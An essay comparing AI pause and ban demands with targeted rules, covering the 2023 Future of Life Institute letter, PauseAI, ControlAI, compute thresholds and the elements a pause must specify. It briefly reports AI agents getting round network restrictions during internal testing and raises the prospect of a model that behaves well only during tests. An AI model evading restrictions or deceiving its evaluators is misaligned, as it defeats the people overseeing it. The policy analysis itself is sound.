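# Bans and pauses versus targeted rules: what AI safety campaigns should demand

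## From a campaign's demand to an enforceable rule

Since 2023, campaigners who fear artificial intelligence (AI) have asked governments and companies to pause, stop or ban work on the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. Many policy specialists ask for narrower measures, such as outside audits or accident reports. The two camps disagree partly about how dangerous the technology is, but much of their disagreement is about method. A few words on a placard can bring people into the street, but somebody still has to write text that a court can apply to a particular company on a particular day.

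On Saturday 21 November 2026, hundreds of people marched from the BBC's offices in central London to the prime minister's office in Downing Street, in a protest organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. Some placards read "Just don't build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat", according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability in all areas. Yeni Şafak quoted one marcher who wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems until people can do it safely.

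Suppose a researcher in an MP's office has to turn the marcher's sentence into an amendment. The amendment must specify what "larger" is measured against, whether the halt covers companies that are improving a model they already have, and who decides that people can now do it safely. The researcher must invent the answers or find someone who has worked them out.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance across most or all cognitive tasks. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Days after the march, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*,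 2026). He called for human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of developers, and public benefit (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), but did not propose a pause.

### Demand, mandate and rule

This section distinguishes between demands, mandates and rules. A demand is what a campaign publicly asks for in placards, petitions and open letters written by its organisers. A mandate is what a legislature orders or authorises in a statute or treaty, often in general terms, and is written by ministers, legislators and their legal drafters. A rule is the enforceable text that specifies what a developer must or must not do. A regulator usually writes the rule, though a legislature can put it directly in the statute.

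The meaning of a campaign's demand can change before any legislator is involved, because even the campaign's own explanation leaves a drafter with choices to make. In October 2024 the headline demand of PauseAI (2024) was a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. The group defined these as models with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or models whose capabilities people expect to exceed GPT-4's. A developer can calculate the first two, but the third needs an official to decide what capabilities to expect. Dropping the capability test would make the rule simpler but miss a small, very capable model, while keeping it would require a new office to apply it. PauseAI also wanted an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size,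 and gave 1 billion parameters as an example, which is a thousandth of the parameter limit in its definition.

A campaign can also gather support under one wording and draft law under another. More than 100 British parliamentarians support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, so an MP could sign the statement in good faith and still vote against the bill.

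Another kind of mandate delegates the decision to pause. A House of Commons committee wants a new regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Parliament itself would not order a pause. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. Campaigners who want training to stop now would get a regulator that might stop it later or never. But Britain has no such regulator today, and the committee included the lack of powers to halt unsafe development in its list of ten weaknesses.

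### Pause, ban, moratorium, targeted ask

A pause is a halt that is set to end on a given date or when a condition is met. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

A ban, such as ControlAI's draft bill, is a prohibition with no planned end, though it may include a way to lift it. A pause works as a ban if its condition for ending is never met. PauseAI wants its halt to last until people know how to build powerful systems safely, and it accepts that they may never find out, in which case it thinks nobody should ever train such systems.

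"Moratorium" formally means an official suspension, but people use the word loosely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft agreement between states, includes a "Moratorium Threshold" for AI systems and would also commit states to banning human-level AI outright. A moratorium counts as a pause if it has a planned end, and otherwise as a ban.

A targeted ask is a request for one specified duty or limit that leaves development otherwise lawful. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records an amendment to a cyber-security bill that the Conservative MP Ben Spencer moved in February 2026. It would have required the bill's incident reports to also state whether the incident involved a kind of failure new to the sector, with autonomous or adaptive machine-learning systems materially involved. The amendment is far more precise than a campaign slogan, giving the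 clause, page and line where the words should go, but lawyers could still argue over "materially".

### How a model is made, and where a law can apply

To train a frontier model, developers rent or build data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers. PauseAI's proposal relies on that concentration, listing chip tracking, energy monitoring and inspections of data centres and chip factories as ways to check that nobody is breaking a pause. A proposal by Sobel, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, also targets hardware by letting a minister order British data centres to shut down in an emergency. The text, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, requires reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre has caused, or contributed to, a compromise of network and information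 systems. The Commons had not considered it by early June 2026, and in a later PoliticsHome article Sobel urged the House of Lords to take it up. Because the power depends on suspected damage, it would not stop a training run that showed no sign of causing any.

Pre-training comes next. The developer sets up a neural network, a mathematical function whose parameters start at random values, and has it predict the next fragment of a text. After each batch of predictions, a program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run repeats this over trillions of fragments and takes weeks or months. Because the developer has to plan and pay for the run in advance, a law can require a licence before it begins.

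A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user wants. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can do it, so a regulator would struggle even to notice it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers rely on it to improve models at programming, mathematics and long computer tasks. A pause that stopped only new pre-training runs would still let a company use reinforcement learning to improve its existing models.

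Companies then use a model themselves, often for months, before releasing it. A law that applied only at release would miss anything that went wrong in that period. Yeni Şafak reported that during internal testing in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Commons committee wants its safeguards to apply during development for this sort of reason.

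A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, in which case it can withdraw the model if a regulator orders it to. Or it can publish the parameters for anyone to download, but once people have copied them widely, no regulator can recall them.

### Training compute

Legislators who want a number usually reach for training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOPS with a capital S often means operations per second, which is a speed.) For the standard kind of language model there is a rule of thumb:

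training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of training text

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to calculate the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) would therefore reach PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion fragments of text, and a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) would reach it after about 1.7 trillion.

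A top AI chip of 2023 could carry out roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so ten thousand of them would need about 29 days to do 10²⁵ operations. The main attraction of a compute limit is that the developer knows before a run whether it will cross the limit, and an inspector can check afterwards, because a run of that size leaves invoices and electricity bills. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

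The public fears what AI models can do, though, and a limit on training compute controls that only indirectly. As researchers find better training methods, it takes fewer operations to train a model of the same ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year. The 2023 draft treaty therefore has states lower its thresholds over time, which means someone must have the authority to lower them.

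### The organisations

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the 2023 letter. PauseAI was founded the same year (Transformer, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*) and says it is active in more than 14 countries (PauseAI, 2026); PauseAI UK is its British chapter. In March 2026 Stop the AI Race planned a march past the San Francisco offices of the developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask the chief executive of every major laboratory to commit publicly to a conditional global pause. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi has since announced a further march by the group to call on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

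ControlAI spends much of its effort on legislators. It claims to have briefed more than 300 of them in four countries, and it drafts bills and amendments for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, studies what an international halt would require. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) drew on MIRI's research to propose a treaty with a monitoring body, bans on large-scale training and limits on research, and acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on large developers, so it has done more than most of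 the other groups to promote targeted rules.

### Two claims about simple demands

Critics of the mass campaigns hold that simple demands lead to bad rules. Organisers choose words that fit on a placard, and a legislator who wants to satisfy the crowd has a strong incentive to enact those words. The result is a mis-specified rule, one that satisfies the wording of the demand but misses its aim or works against it. In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI accepts that a pause in one country could leave the first AGI to a less cooperative developer elsewhere, and it proposes an international treaty to address this. Yet its 2024 proposal also urged individual countries to act "right now". A parliament that followed only that part of the advice would have met the campaign's simple demand but might have made matters worse.

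Defenders reply that a campaign's simple demand need not be an enforceable rule, because its role is to create the political authority under which specialists can write good rules. PauseAI UK works this way. Its organisers wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that detailed policy is not their comparative advantage and that they generally defer to groups such as MIRI for treaty texts and enforcement mechanisms. An international agency would decide when development could resume. The group also does some narrow work itself. In January 2026 it sent Parliament written evidence on the cyber-security bill (PauseAI UK, 2026), and the MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled one of its proposed amendments. This connects a protest movement to legislative text, but the connection is thin, since it consists of one MP and one amendment, which the campaigners drafted themselves.

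The two sides agree more than they tend to admit that the slogans on placards shouldn't be written directly into law. They disagree about whether a parliament under pressure would copy the slogan into the statute anyway, or pass a general power and let people with technical knowledge fill in the details. It may also do neither. At the time of the February 2026 march in London, PauseAI complained that the British government had produced no new AI safety legislation, "not even a consultation".

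## The 2023 open letter and what its signers meant by a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March 2023, had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Most of the letter is argument, and the demand takes up three sentences in the middle. Every AI laboratory should at once stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and the halt should last "at least 6 months". The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories cannot arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter later adds that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general".

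The letter's demand is fairly exact for a petition, since it specifies an activity, a threshold and a minimum length. But a laboratory director who wanted to comply on 23 March would have had to ask the institute for clarification.

### What the wording leaves open

The director's first problem would have been the threshold. "More powerful" describes what a system can do, and a developer can measure that only after training it. One system can also be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. If OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 until it was clearly better, the result would be more powerful than GPT-4, so the letter, read literally, would forbid the work. Yet the letter also calls for laboratories to keep making the best existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable", and some of that work makes a model more capable too.

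The institute set the threshold at the level of the leading product, so the pause would also have affected companies unevenly. OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while a competitor with a weaker model could have kept training until it caught up.

The call to "all AI labs" would in practice have applied to few of them, because nearly all fell below the threshold. "All key actors" is harder to interpret. The letter doesn't specify whether a Chinese company or a military laboratory counts as one, or whether the others should start the pause without it.

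The letter calls for a pause of at least six months and sets no maximum. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols should ensure that any system following them is safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter does not say whether training may resume once the protocols exist, or whether it must wait if they don't. A footnote supports the standard by citing the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That test is much easier to meet, since an ordinary car passes it even though nobody could show beyond reasonable doubt that the car is safe.

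The letter calls for a "verifiable" pause but doesn't say who would verify it. It asks outside experts to oversee the protocols, which is different from checking that nobody is training a large model. Anyone drafting the government moratorium would have to decide how long counts as "quickly", which governments should act, and whether the moratorium should also last six months. The precedents in another footnote don't settle how long it should last, because they include human cloning and eugenics, and laws against human cloning are generally bans rather than pauses.

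### The institute's answers

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) restated the demand as a pause on training models "larger than GPT-4 for 6 months", changing "more powerful" to "larger" and dropping "at least". Critics had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it gave no number for that threshold.

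A compute threshold would have solved the director's problem of judging a model before training it. It would also have changed the demand, because a company could have spent the six months fine-tuning GPT-4 into something better. Outsiders would have struggled to work out the limit, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute.

The FAQ was firmer about who had to stop, specifying "a very small pool of actors" able to train at that scale. It expressed hope that the companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely, and acknowledged that the governance measures in the letter, such as new regulators and an auditing system, would take longer than six months. In response to the worry about competitors, it said six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

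Even where these answers are clear, it is uncertain who agreed with them, because the FAQ opens with a warning that it does not necessarily reflect the signers' views. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signers did not help draft it and learned of it only when asked to sign.

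The Future of Life Institute's follow-up paper of 12 April, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), described the letter as a call for laboratories to stop development "until they have protocols in place" that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Under this description, the pause would end when the protocols were ready rather than after the fixed term in the FAQ. This weakens the FAQ's answer about competitors, because such a pause might last long enough for others to catch up.

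Most of the paper is about other things. It makes seven recommendations to governments:

- independent audits and certification of certain AI systems before deployment
- control of access to large amounts of computing power
- national AI agencies
- liability for harm that AI causes
- measures to prevent and trace leaks of models
- more public money for technical safety research
- standards for identifying AI-generated content

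None of these recommendations is a moratorium. The second comes closest, since it would require a comprehensive risk assessment before a developer could get access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, and software built into AI chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. This answers the question of who would verify a halt, but governments had no such system in April 2023 and could hardly have built one in time to check a pause that was supposed to start immediately. The institute conceded that its recommendations might not be achievable within six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers worked on them.

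So within three weeks a public demand for a pause had gained a policy programme of targeted proposals. These were mostly sensible, and a legislator could have started on them without any pause. But people had signed only the letter, which covers some of the same ground in a single sentence.

The demand became looser as people repeated it. Fortune (2023) reported a call for a six-month moratorium on "the development of advanced A.I. systems", which dropped the GPT-4 threshold and replaced training with development. In its own newsletter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to "temporarily pause training powerful models". Russell, one of the experts the institute had consulted on the wording, complained that many people had misunderstood the letter and thought it banned AI research. He explained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is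 Really About* that it sought a pause on the "development and release" of still more powerful models, so that regulation could catch up. That is a broader halt than the one he had signed. The letter asks only for a pause in training, so a company could have released a stronger model that it had already trained.

### Why early signers signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers what they had meant. They emailed the first hundred signers with publicly available addresses and, hoping for more replies, nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 of the contributors directly, and the others filled in one of two online forms. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

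Almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer really expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University signed even though he disagreed with both the request and the reasons for it, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

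Others did want the halt. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision", and the software developer Simon Mendelsohn wanted the extra time to prepare. Every respondent thought AI development was moving too fast.

They signed mostly for the effect a public statement might have. Reiner thought the letter would make it easier for cautious companies to slow down, since a firm that does so alone risks losing ground to its competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference where a thousand signatures wouldn't. Baeza-Yates signed because he saw that the famous names would bring publicity. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, would be content if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulation "even if the moratorium failed".

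The respondents disagreed more about what should happen next. James Koppel, a software researcher, in effect wanted a ban. He did not think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to try. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but asked for powers to examine training data and methods. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong regulation of industry that left research alone. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, would have restricted public access to the largest models. Most respondents did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, and talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. A cap on new training runs would do little to stop people using existing chatbots to write phishing emails.

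Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and they admit to a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". Their respondents chose to reply and came from the group of experts whom the institute had approached early, so they may not resemble the many thousands who signed later after reading about the letter in the news. Most of the dated conversations and replies also come from late April or early May, when a month had passed without a pause and it was easy to say one had never expected it. The students also put the total at over 50,000 signatures, well above the institute's own counts. The study cannot establish what share of all signers wanted a pause, but a few clear cases are enough to show that people who favored incompatible policies signed the same sentence.

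### What the critics thought they were rejecting

The letter's opponents also disagreed about what it proposed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, refused to sign. He later said that a pause by the signers alone would be useless, because "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and he asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. By the end, a gifted amateur at home would have as much computing power as a data centre has today, and "random actors" would replace the handful of leading companies, which at least know one another.

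The monitoring question is a strong objection, and the letter contains no answer to it. The argument about chips is much weaker against a six-month pause, because hardware improves far less in six months than in ten years. The argument does apply to a pause that ends only when protocols are ready, which is how the institute was describing the demand by mid-April.

In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the pause as a voluntary agreement among the companies, four at most, that could train anything more powerful than GPT-4 in the next six months. He thought it would barely slow progress, since they could still gather data, fine-tune models and connect them to other software. He supported the letter anyway, "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and for the precedent it would set. If rivals cooperated once on something small, they might believe they could do it again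 when it mattered more. He dismissed critics who wanted every later step spelled out first, arguing that people who insist on this never coordinate at all.

This is the best defence of the letter's vagueness, but it relies on a selective reading. Mowshowitz insisted that the pause was not a political proposal and that nobody was suggesting governments enforce the first step. But the letter says that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies don't act quickly, and there was never much sign that the companies would. His main worry was about another sentence, which says that developers should build powerful AI only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". He thought no technology with wide social effects could meet that test in advance, so it came close to an unacknowledged ban. He also passed on questions from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked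 why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz answered the first by saying that six weeks would achieve nothing and the companies would never accept six years, which is a political reason for the number rather than a technical one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought six months was far too short. He called the letter a step in the right direction but declined to sign it because he wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether.

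Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If so, OpenAI could claim to be observing the pause already while it kept adding features to GPT-4.

Other critics thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that it invoked speculative risks and ignored the versions of each problem that were already harming people. He thought trying to contain AI was neither feasible nor useful. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two sets of concerns were not mutually exclusive. That is a fair description of the letter's concerns, which include propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of human control. But its main remedy, a halt to training larger models, would leave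 the systems that worried Narayanan in use.

### Six months later

No pause followed the letter. On 30 May 2023, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that it saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and thought competition had intensified. In September, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". His main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, when many feared being branded scaremongers. He considered the letter a great success, citing US Senate hearings and politicians who now felt comfortable asking about AI.

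Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also signed, remembered it in much the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he said he had wanted to make experts' growing fears known and "to see how people responded". The title is odd, since the letter had asked for a pause of at least six months and no pause had begun. By then the institute counted more than 30,000 signers and was asking governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems and license their deployment. Another signer, the psychologist Gary Marcus, was less pleased because he saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

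Tegmark still wanted a pause. He told Albergotti that he wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator, and that its safety standards would themselves cause a pause, because companies would have to wait until they could meet them. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter still thinks a pause* reported that he considered a halt necessary until the world had agreed on safety standards. This was at least the third end point the institute had given for a pause, after the six months in the FAQ and the laboratory protocols in the follow-up paper.

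The letter's vagueness seems to have left it without a mandate that anyone could state. Koppel and Perilli could both sign because they did not have to choose between a permanent stop and no stop at all, and a legislator who wanted to honour their signatures would have to overrule one of them. It is less clear that the vagueness helped the letter gather its 30,000 signatures. Vardi signed despite disagreeing with almost every line, and someone willing to do that might well have signed a more exact text. If enough signers were like him, the institute could have included a compute figure and an exit condition and lost very few names.

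## What a pause has to specify

A complete definition of a pause has to settle eight things: which activity stops, above what threshold, who must stop, what starts the pause, what ends it, how anyone checks compliance, what happens to a developer who carries on, and which work is exempt. Campaigners rarely settle all eight. The 2023 letter, for example, lacked a compute figure and an exit condition, among other gaps. A different answer to just one of the eight can change which projects have to stop.

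Four imaginary projects show how much depends on the answers. When a pause comes into force, a company is about to train a new model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is also starting two months of reinforcement learning on its existing model, which will add about 10²⁴ FLOP to the 2 × 10²⁵ used in pre-training, and it has a finished model ready for release. A hospital is fine-tuning an older, freely downloadable model to summarise patients' notes. That model has 70 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

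### What goes wrong when a parameter is missing

If legislators write only that "AI development" must pause, the company will probably stop its new run, but the reinforcement-learning team may argue that it is improving an existing product, and the release team may argue that development is over. Even experienced campaigners conflate different activities. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, the campaigner Holly Elmore defined a pause as a halt to developing "more advanced AI than we currently have", and in the next sentence as a halt to training that takes "significantly more resources". These definitions differ in scope because two months of reinforcement learning could easily make the company's model more advanced while adding only 5% to its training compute.

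Without a threshold, the pause stops the hospital too. A threshold in FLOP protects the hospital only if the drafter also decides which computation to add together. The reinforcement learning uses a tenth of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit if counted alone, but it brings the model's total to 2.1 × 10²⁵. If each run counts separately, the company can also split its new run into four and keep each one under the limit.

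The drafter must then decide who has to stop. A law that binds only domestic data centres lets a company rent chips abroad and direct the training run from its existing offices. Parliament could instead bind any company that sells its models in Britain, wherever it trains them, but that would miss a foreign laboratory with no British customers.

A pause can start immediately, on a set date, or when a specified event occurs. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes a treaty under which AI development would pause when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judge the risks unacceptable. This gives the decision to people who have examined the models. But unless the treaty sets a standard for "unacceptable", two institutes could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the pause had begun.

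If nobody specifies how a pause ends, resuming training requires a new decision, which somebody can always block. A fixed end date avoids this, but training then resumes whether or not anybody has made it safer. A condition ties the end to the purpose of the pause, but somebody has to judge whether it has been met. PauseAI's condition is that people know how to build powerful systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. An engineer might certify the safety part, but it is hard to imagine who could certify democratic control to the satisfaction of both the US and Chinese governments.

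If nobody can check, a company that obeys can't know whether its rivals do. How hard it is to check depends on the activity. On the earlier figures for a 2023 chip, the new run would take ten thousand chips about 87 days, and an inspector could find that many working on one job. The reinforcement learning needs only about 500 of the same chips for its two months. It also consists largely of running the model on practice tasks, which from outside looks much like serving customers. A pause that covers reinforcement learning therefore needs inspectors who can see what a chip is computing, and few data centres would welcome them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would commit states to building the means to detect and halt dangerous development, which is sensible but implies that those means won't exist when the treaty takes effect.

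Without a penalty, complying with a pause is voluntary. A small fixed fine isn't much better, since a company that expects to earn billions by being first can treat it as a cost of training. The drafter could tie the fine to worldwide revenue, make executives personally liable, or order the company to delete the resulting model. None of these works on a government that runs its own laboratory, so a treaty needs some other threat, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

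The exemptions matter most to people who never expected the law to affect them, such as the hospital and the company's security staff. If the security staff discover that a released model helps people break into computer networks, they will probably want to fine-tune it to refuse those requests. A pause on all training would make that fix illegal, because fine-tuning is a form of training.

### Five positions in one debate

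In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation, hosted a debate on pausing AI. Almost everyone taking part thought AI was dangerous. The following month the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that the participants couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would help.

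The participants roughly agreed on what a successful pause would contain. Governments would ban models above some threshold, such as GPT-4's training compute, and would monitor advanced chips to enforce the ban at home. They would refuse to export chips to countries that didn't join. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would remain legal, perhaps under a regulator. So the company would have to abandon its new run, while the hospital could carry on. But the participants disagreed about when the ban should begin and end, and Alexander sorted their views into five positions.

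The letter asked for a **simple pause**, in which companies stop for six months or somewhat longer. The organisers could not find anyone to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway, so the pause might not stop anything. If it did stop a run, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and companies would use the accumulated hardware all at once when the pause ended. Alexander calls this a compute overhang, and it worried participants because gradual progress gives researchers a chance to find faults in weaker systems first. Careful companies would also lose ground to careless ones.

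The overhang argument, like Hassabis's objection about chips, gets stronger the longer the pause lasts. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months and nearly sixfold in five years.

Supporters of a **surgical pause** want to time the six months, or the two years, to begin just before models become dangerous, because researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced models to experiment on. The pause can then last almost as long as the leader's lead over its rivals. Alexander reasons that if China is two years behind, the West should stop for 1.9999 years. A single leading company could pause alone and use its lead to work on safety, though it would get more time if others joined. Nobody knows how far away the danger is or how long the lead is, and Alexander admits that the proposal is essentially a plea to be strategic.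 It would leave all four projects running today unless someone thought the new model was the dangerous one.

David Manheim, one of the participants, argued for a **regulatory pause**, which ends when governments have set up an agency to oversee AI. The agency would quickly approve small models and minor new uses of old ones, so the pause would hardly affect the hospital. It would test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. This position has the clearest exit condition of the five, because anyone can see whether an agency has started work.

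Alexander argues for regulation on the grounds that regulators fail in a predictable direction, blocking good things along with bad ones. His main example, nuclear power, is weaker than he makes it sound. He claims that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, and that no plant was built until 2023. But a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors started up after 1975, many with permits from before the commission existed. Medicines are a better example, because American regulators approve few dangerous drugs and patients die while waiting for useful ones. But an AI agency could also fail in the other direction, by approving a dangerous model that had learned to behave well only during tests.

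People who expect that kind of deception, or who think even testing a very capable model could be catastrophic, tend to favour a **total stop**. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended this view in the debate. A stop would end the company's training, including the reinforcement learning if the stop covered all improvement. It would get harder to maintain over time, because some countries would stay out, and chips and training methods would improve until people could train a cutting-edge model on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or abandon the stop. Alexander thought a stop could still buy a few decades.

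The remaining position is **no pause**. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would push work into countries outside it, where safety would probably get less attention, and that developers could use data centres there without leaving home. She also expected the fight over when to lift the pause to have little to do with the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a pause might never end, while others fear it would collapse. He pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent and regulators so strict that an industry almost stopped building. Alexander took this worry seriously. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. He doesn't show how he got either number, but anyone who believes something like them has a strong reason to demand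 an exit condition.

There was little debate because most participants posted an essay and left. In a later post that Alexander quotes, Manheim wrote that his biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were". He thought many opponents were attacking something that supporters did not want. He also found a sizeable group that wanted to return to the AI that existed before GPT-4, which would require a threshold low enough to make existing products illegal. He was still hopeful, because he thought most of the remaining disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expect AI to be easy to control oppose a pause, and he believed that most people who don't expect this would accept evidence that a particular system is safe. If so, the dispute over the exit condition might narrow as evidence comes in.

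### One country or two

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), Alexander complains about a different confusion. In this comic dialogue, a supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China, with each side able to check that the other is complying. The opponent replies that America can't pause alone because China would win, and keeps giving the same reply when the supporter explains again.

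Under the supporter's plan, the two countries would first build ways to monitor each other's data centres. They would agree on a red line, an event that would start the pause, and on green lines, the safeguards required before winding it down. Companies would slow down the training of new models but keep running the ones people already use. The dialogue specifies who would pause, what would start and end the pause, which activity it would cover and, in outline, how it would be verified, but leaves the threshold and the penalty open.

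Alexander claims that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and he supports this with good quotations. PauseAI writes that it is "primarily asking for an international pause", and that China must sign the treaty. Yudkowsky's book rejects the idea of one country stopping and falling behind. David Krueger, who spoke at the year's protests, sets out a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then everyone else.

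Yet the opponent's reading has some basis in PauseAI's advice that individual countries act immediately. The proposal singles out "especially the US" before it explains why a global pause is needed, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would reasonably think the group wanted America to go first. If PauseAI wants the US to pause only alongside China, it could fix this by specifying that the American pause begins only when China's does.

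Some objections apply even to a mutual pause. China might refuse, or sign and then cheat, as the pause supporter in Alexander's dialogue readily admits. A mutual halt to training would also let China keep building chips and chip factories, where it lags furthest behind. An American negotiator who cared about the lead would want the treaty to cover hardware too, which would make it much larger. The opponent in the dialogue never raises this objection, so readers who share his conclusion for better reasons will not find their view there.

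### What campaigners ask for now

In February 2025, PauseAI revised its proposal to call for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general AI systems. It now uses a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to medicine, instead of a comparison with GPT-4. This is an improvement in that anyone can give a model an exam. But GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023, and smaller models that anyone can download have since reached that score. The limits on parameters and training compute are unchanged, and the pause would cover a model that crosses any one of the three thresholds.

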